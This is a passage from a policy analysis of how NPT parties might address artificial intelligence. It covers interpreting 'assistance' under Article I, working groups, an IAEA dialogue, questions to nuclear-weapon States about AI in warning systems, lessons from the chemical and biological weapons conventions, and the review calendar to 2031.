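The word "knows" needs more care, because Article I does not mention knowledge. The understanding only lists what assistance "includes", so a government could still argue that other help counts, such as help from a state that should have known better. Defining assistance as help given knowingly would narrow the article and give careless governments a defence.

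Some governments would want to go further. The table tests six possible additions.

| Possible addition | Interpretation or change? |
|---|---|
| A company's help counts as the state's if officials told the company to give it | Interpretation: it applies the existing rules on state responsibility |
| Simulating a complete warhead is "manufacture" | Disputed: it fits the American purpose test but not the narrow reading of the word |
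| Every party must prevent its companies from helping a weapons programme | Change: the treaty has no such duty |
| Non-nuclear-weapon States may not give such help | Change: Article I binds only nuclear-weapon States |
| Advice to a terrorist group is forbidden assistance | Change: the ban on assistance covers only help to states |
| Publishing a capable open-weight model is always assistance | Change: it removes any link to a state that receives help |

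The additions that would close the largest gaps would change the treaty. The Commission presumed that parties who agree on how to apply a treaty intend to interpret it rather than amend it. It also found no general acceptance that parties can amend a treaty through their later practice alone. If the NPT's parties called a new duty an interpretation, they would also bypass the parliaments that have a say when states ratify amendments under Article VIII.

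The parties could still promise to do these things as a matter of policy. A final document might say that all parties "will take steps to prevent" companies from helping a weapons programme. Interpreters could not use this promise to read such a duty into Article I, but other governments could ask at the next conference what steps each party had taken.

The understanding would have a modest effect. It would not help anyone detect a violation, and no government is known to have argued that an AI model's answers fall outside Article I. The text would mainly prevent a future dispute over this and give export officials something to cite.

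### What could smaller groups do?

A reform that needs every government's consent can fail over an unrelated dispute, so the number of governments that must agree matters as much as the reform's content. The dates in the table are estimates.

| Option | Who must agree | What it could achieve | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | All parties | Settle whether AI help counts as assistance | 2031 |
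| Science and technology working group | Its members; all parties for official status | A shared assessment of risks and uses | 2027 |
| Technical dialogue with the IAEA | The IAEA and interested states | Better evidence on AI in safeguards | 2027 |
| Questions on nuclear-weapon States' reports | Each state that answers; all parties for a formal rule | Answers on AI in nuclear command | 2028 |
| Joint statement | Its signatories | New political promises | At any time |
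| Talks among the five | All five | Common terms for human control | At any time, if China and Russia are willing |
| Action by the IAEA | A majority of its Board, or its director general for a study | An estimate of how much time AI saves a weapons programme | 2027 |
| Action by the Nuclear Suppliers Group | All 48 members | A narrow new entry on the control lists | 2028 |

Williams proposed the working group in 2024. One nuclear-weapon State and one non-nuclear-weapon State would co-chair it, perhaps Britain with Mexico or the United States with South Africa. It would study the risks of emerging technologies and how to reduce them, and identify beneficial uses. Williams also wants the group to include companies, younger experts and developing countries, because much of the relevant knowledge is outside foreign ministries.

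A few governments could start the working group on AI on their own, as Britain and Norway did with their work on verifying disarmament. Official status would give its reports more authority but would need consensus. The 2022 Review Conference created a working group on improving the review process even after failing to agree on a final document. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that the parties were close to adopting a package of reforms by the end of the 2025 Preparatory Committee, but disputes among nuclear-armed states, including China, emerged on the last day. Similar disputes could block a working group on AI if it had to produce an agreed text. It would do better to publish its findings and record where its members disagreed.

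Schiff and Ashtakala suggested a narrower option for the 2026 conference, a technical dialogue with the IAEA on how AI affects verification and non-proliferation. The IAEA could host it in Vienna at any time. The dialogue could start with figures that are still missing, such as how many real events the video software overlooks. It could also examine how American national laboratories use machine learning to compare seized nuclear material with known samples and trace smuggling routes. It would produce evidence faster than a general working group, but it would leave out nuclear command and control, which the IAEA has no mandate to inspect.

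The two proposals also differ in who would lead. Schiff and Ashtakala want the United States, Britain, France and the Vienna Group of Ten to form a coalition. Most of these countries are Western suppliers, so members of the Non-Aligned Movement could easily see the coalition as another suppliers' club. The group Williams describes, with Mexico or South Africa as one of the chairs, would have a better chance of winning their trust.

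### Could other states question the five about AI?

The 2026 conference came close to adopting a procedure that would have let the parties respond without an amendment. Under Rev.3, the draft of 21 May, each of the five nuclear-weapon States would have had a session at Review Conferences to discuss its national report with the other parties. The UN's disarmament office would have collected questions and circulated them in advance. Elbahtimy called this the draft's most concrete element and said the five had been reluctant to accept it.

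The final draft weakened the procedure. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the draft limited it to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary". Nobody defined that term, but Elbahtimy thinks it would probably have excluded international organisations and civil society. The draft still provided for in-person discussions and "exchanges of views" on the reports, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

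Neither draft required the five to report on AI. Other states could have raised it in their questions, though, which might have been more useful than another general promise of human control. They could have asked:

- whether software chooses or ranks the warnings that officers see
- whether officers can also see the original sensor data
- which steps before a launch decision need a person's approval
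- how often exercises include false warnings that the officers do not expect

A government could answer these questions without revealing how to deceive its systems. It might give vague answers, but other parties could compare them with its answers from earlier years. Closed sessions might make officials more candid, but independent experts could not check what they said.

On the last day, after the main document had failed, the United States proposed adopting paragraphs 37 to 43, on the review process, as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia rejected it, and China objected that taking "part of the package" would be selective, the United Nations reported. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not adopt the proposal.

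The parties can adopt separate decisions even when they fail to agree on a review of the treaty. They adopted three in 1995, one of which extended the treaty indefinitely, and others on dates and costs on the last morning of the 2026 conference. But states had accepted parts of the 2026 draft in return for concessions elsewhere, and China and Russia did not want to pass the section on questioning nuclear-weapon States after the rest had collapsed. Hartwell and Spilman had warned in April that a package of separate decisions would be hard to arrange without early planning and broad support, but the American proposal came only hours before the conference ended.

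A separate decision on AI could be easier to adopt than a final document covering many subjects. Suppose a final document faces five independent disputes, each with a 20 per cent chance of blocking it. The document would have about a 33 per cent chance of adoption (0.8⁵), while a separate decision that faced only the dispute over AI would have an 80 per cent chance. In practice the disputes are not independent, because governments withhold consent on one subject to gain something on another. Supporters would therefore need to agree before the conference that the decision on AI would stand even if everything else failed.

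Any of the five nuclear-weapon States could take written questions on AI without waiting for a rule. Britain did something similar in 2019, when, according to Williams, it discussed its draft report with other governments and outside experts. In 2025 Ireland spoke for 49 parties that wanted more transparency and accountability, so plenty of governments would be willing to submit questions.

### What could willing states promise?

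Some parties could issue a joint statement on AI, which would need the consent of only the countries that join it. The United Nations reported that 116 parties joined a statement on disarmament education in May 2026. A statement on AI could attract similar numbers, but if it only expressed concern, it would add little to what the same countries already say at the General Assembly.

Non-nuclear-weapon States with advanced technology industries, such as Canada, South Korea, Japan and Germany, could more usefully promise not to let AI services on their territory assist any nuclear weapons programme. Article I does not bind them, so this would be a new commitment. They could keep the promise through their own export and criminal laws, and no other party could veto it. The promise would not be a subsequent agreement, because most parties would not have joined it. Interpreters could still give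 it some weight as evidence of how those States understand the treaty.

Hartwell and Spilman warn that coalition statements can create tiers of commitment and deepen divisions. That risk seems small if the signatories restrict their own conduct, and larger if they set conditions for everyone else.

The five nuclear-weapon States could also act as a group. They have met since 2009 in the P5 process, though it stalled in 2018 after Russia poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Williams suggested that they hear expert briefings on AI and jointly promise to keep a human in the loop. Each already makes its own version of this promise, so a joint text would mostly require them to agree on wording, but the conference showed how hard that is.

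The United States (2026) told the committee on disarmament on 1 May that it was seeking "willing partners" for new multilateral agreements on strategic stability and arms control. It also said it had sent the other four nuclear-weapon states detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing, although several delegations told the Arms Control Association that the content was unclear (*The 11th NPT RevCon*). On 21 May the United States, Britain and France jointly urged all five states to take part in multilateral talks. China's disarmament chief had already said that his country had "no interest" in such talks, because he saw them as an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others, Flatoff and Kimball report.

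China might be more willing to discuss AI separately. It has agreed to a regular dialogue on AI with the United States, and a conversation about false alarms would not require it to accept limits on its growing arsenal. BASIC's *Envisioning Future Pathways for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), a report by early-career nuclear specialists, includes one group's scenario in which states in the mid-2030s voluntarily share information about AI failures and misclassified signals. Airlines improved safety by sharing information about accidents and near misses. But a government that explains exactly how its warning software failed also tells an enemy how to fool it. The five nuclear-weapon states might start by sharing information about failures in commercial or civil systems and agreeing on how to tell one another quickly about a false alarm.

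### The IAEA and the suppliers

The IAEA has already strengthened the treaty's verification without an amendment, through the voluntary Additional Protocol. Hartwell and Spilman cite the former American official Robert Einhorn, who traces some of the protocol's ideas to proposals at the 1990 Review Conference. That conference failed to adopt a final declaration, so a proposal on AI could still be useful later even if the conference that discusses it also fails to adopt one.

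A new protocol covering weapons simulations would be very hard to negotiate, because inspectors would need access to data centres and governments would fear exposing commercial and military secrets. A study would be much easier to arrange. The IAEA's director general could ask SAGSI, a standing group of outside experts on safeguards, how much AI shortens the time a country needs to make weapons material. The answer could change how often inspectors visit particular plants under their existing powers. The IAEA's Board could also request the study by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could block it alone.

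The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members might accept a narrow control-list entry for AI models trained on controlled nuclear data. The entry would bind companies through national law, which a statement from an NPT conference cannot do. But it would also affect countries that had no say in drafting it.

### How other weapons treaties get scientific advice

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. The director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, appoints the board's 25 members from experts nominated by governments. The members serve as individuals, so they don't have to defend their governments' positions. They can set up temporary groups on particular subjects, and started one on AI in 2025.

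Their advice has informed a dispute over what the convention means. The board concluded that nobody could safely spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system to subdue a crowd. In 2021 the convention's parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that such use is inconsistent with the convention's exception for law enforcement. The vote gave the majority a clear common position, but because ten parties opposed it, it was not an agreement of all the parties under the Vienna Convention.

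The chemical convention is also easier to update, because a simplified procedure allows technical changes to its lists of chemicals without ratification by every parliament. After the Skripal poisoning in March 2018, its parties added the family of nerve agents used in the attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. The NPT has no lists of its own to update, since the supplier groups keep the lists of nuclear items.

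The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to the NPT's position. It has no inspectorate and only a tiny support staff. In December 2022 its parties decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, but their working group ended 2024 without agreement on the details. One question was whether the mechanism should give every country a seat or leave the work to a smaller panel of experts.

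The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been good at agreeing on how to interpret it. Its main article bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not mention using them. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add "use". The review conference instead reaffirmed that use would effectively violate the existing article, since using a weapon requires having it first. An understanding on AI would likewise need to be tied to words already in the NPT.

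| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent science advisers | 25 independent experts | None by the end of 2024 | None for the treaty as a whole; the IAEA has advisers on safeguards |
| Organisation that carries out the treaty | A large one with inspectors | A small support unit | The IAEA for safeguards; the UN's disarmament office organises meetings |
| Easy way to update technical lists | Yes | No lists | No lists in the treaty |

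The chemical board is the better model for the NPT, because independent experts can publish findings that some governments dislike. A nuclear version would have less information to draw on, since experts in warhead design cannot discuss it in public. It could still assess AI in safeguards, export controls and command systems, and it could begin without consensus if a group of governments paid for it.

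### Do these reforms miss the real problem?

Many supporters of disarmament do not think AI is the treaty's main problem. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026) argues that the basic problem is the nuclear-armed states' refusal to eliminate their weapons. On this view, a working group on AI would give the five nuclear-weapon states a more comfortable subject to discuss while they expand their arsenals. Williams, who supports the group, also accepts that emerging technologies could distract from disarmament and worsen existing divisions.

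To guard against this, any agreed text on AI should include the Stockholm Initiative's statement that managing these technologies does not directly implement Article VI. Other states should raise questions about AI in nuclear forces during the discussion of disarmament reports, so that they can ask about warhead numbers in the same session.

Staff are scarcer than meeting time. The three Main Committees held 21 formal meetings in 2026, and their subsidiary bodies held another eight, according to the transcript published by the United Nations (2026). One meeting on AI would have taken about 3 per cent of that time. But a small country may have only one diplomat for all disarmament subjects. That diplomat could read a working group's short report, but could not attend monthly sessions on AI in Vienna, Geneva and New York.

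Non-nuclear-weapon States have different worries. Safeguards fall almost entirely on them, so anything the IAEA does about AI will affect them first. Suppliers could also use an understanding on assistance to justify refusing AI tools to their engineers. The sample text's protection of peaceful exchanges is meant to prevent this, but a final document cannot make a company answer an engineer's question. A fairer package would begin with reports from the nuclear-weapon States and add training and supervised access to AI for developing countries. Any request for more information from non-nuclear-weapon States would also apply to the five nuclear-weapon States where possible.

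Under the consensus rule, a single dispute can deadlock a Review Conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them, because regional disputes caused deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Following this advice would help, but Iran and the United States were unlikely to leave their war out of a conference on nuclear weapons.

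Hartwell and Spilman suggest a document in two parts, with a short text that everyone accepts and an annex that records other proposals and perhaps how much support each had. They also find no clear link between agreed final documents and later progress. Elbahtimy does not accept that the treaty works just as well without agreed documents, because he thinks repeated failure weakens its political authority. On AI, an annex could have preserved the wording on human control that disappeared from the 2026 drafts and recorded who supported it, but an interpretation of "assist" that appeared only in an annex would have little legal weight.

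### The calendar to 2031

The parties will hold no treaty meeting in 2027. Viet had offered them a quicker cycle, with a first preparatory session in August 2027 and a Review Conference in 2030. The Netherlands, speaking for itself and 30 other countries, proposed a conference in 2030 with only two preparatory sessions, in 2028 and 2029. The group also wanted a "rolling agenda" and a permanent bureau of chairs, which could help carry work over from one session to the next. The parties did not reach consensus on the proposed dates and returned to the traditional schedule.

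| Date | Meeting | What supporters of an AI text could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | Start a working group and a dialogue with the IAEA |
| 10–21 July 2028, Vienna | First Preparatory Committee session | Present early findings; invite the five to answer questions |
| 2029, Geneva | Second session | Circulate a draft understanding |
| 2030, New York | Third session | Try to agree on recommendations |
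| 2031, New York | Twelfth Review Conference | Adopt the understanding, separately if necessary |

Kuramitsu and colleagues report that the third session has repeatedly failed to produce recommendations by consensus, though under the rules agreed in 2000 it should make every effort to do so. A draft that first appeared in 2030 would probably fail too. If a working group circulated one in 2029, government lawyers would have about two years to object to its wording, and its supporters would have time to find out whether Russia or any other state rejected the idea itself.
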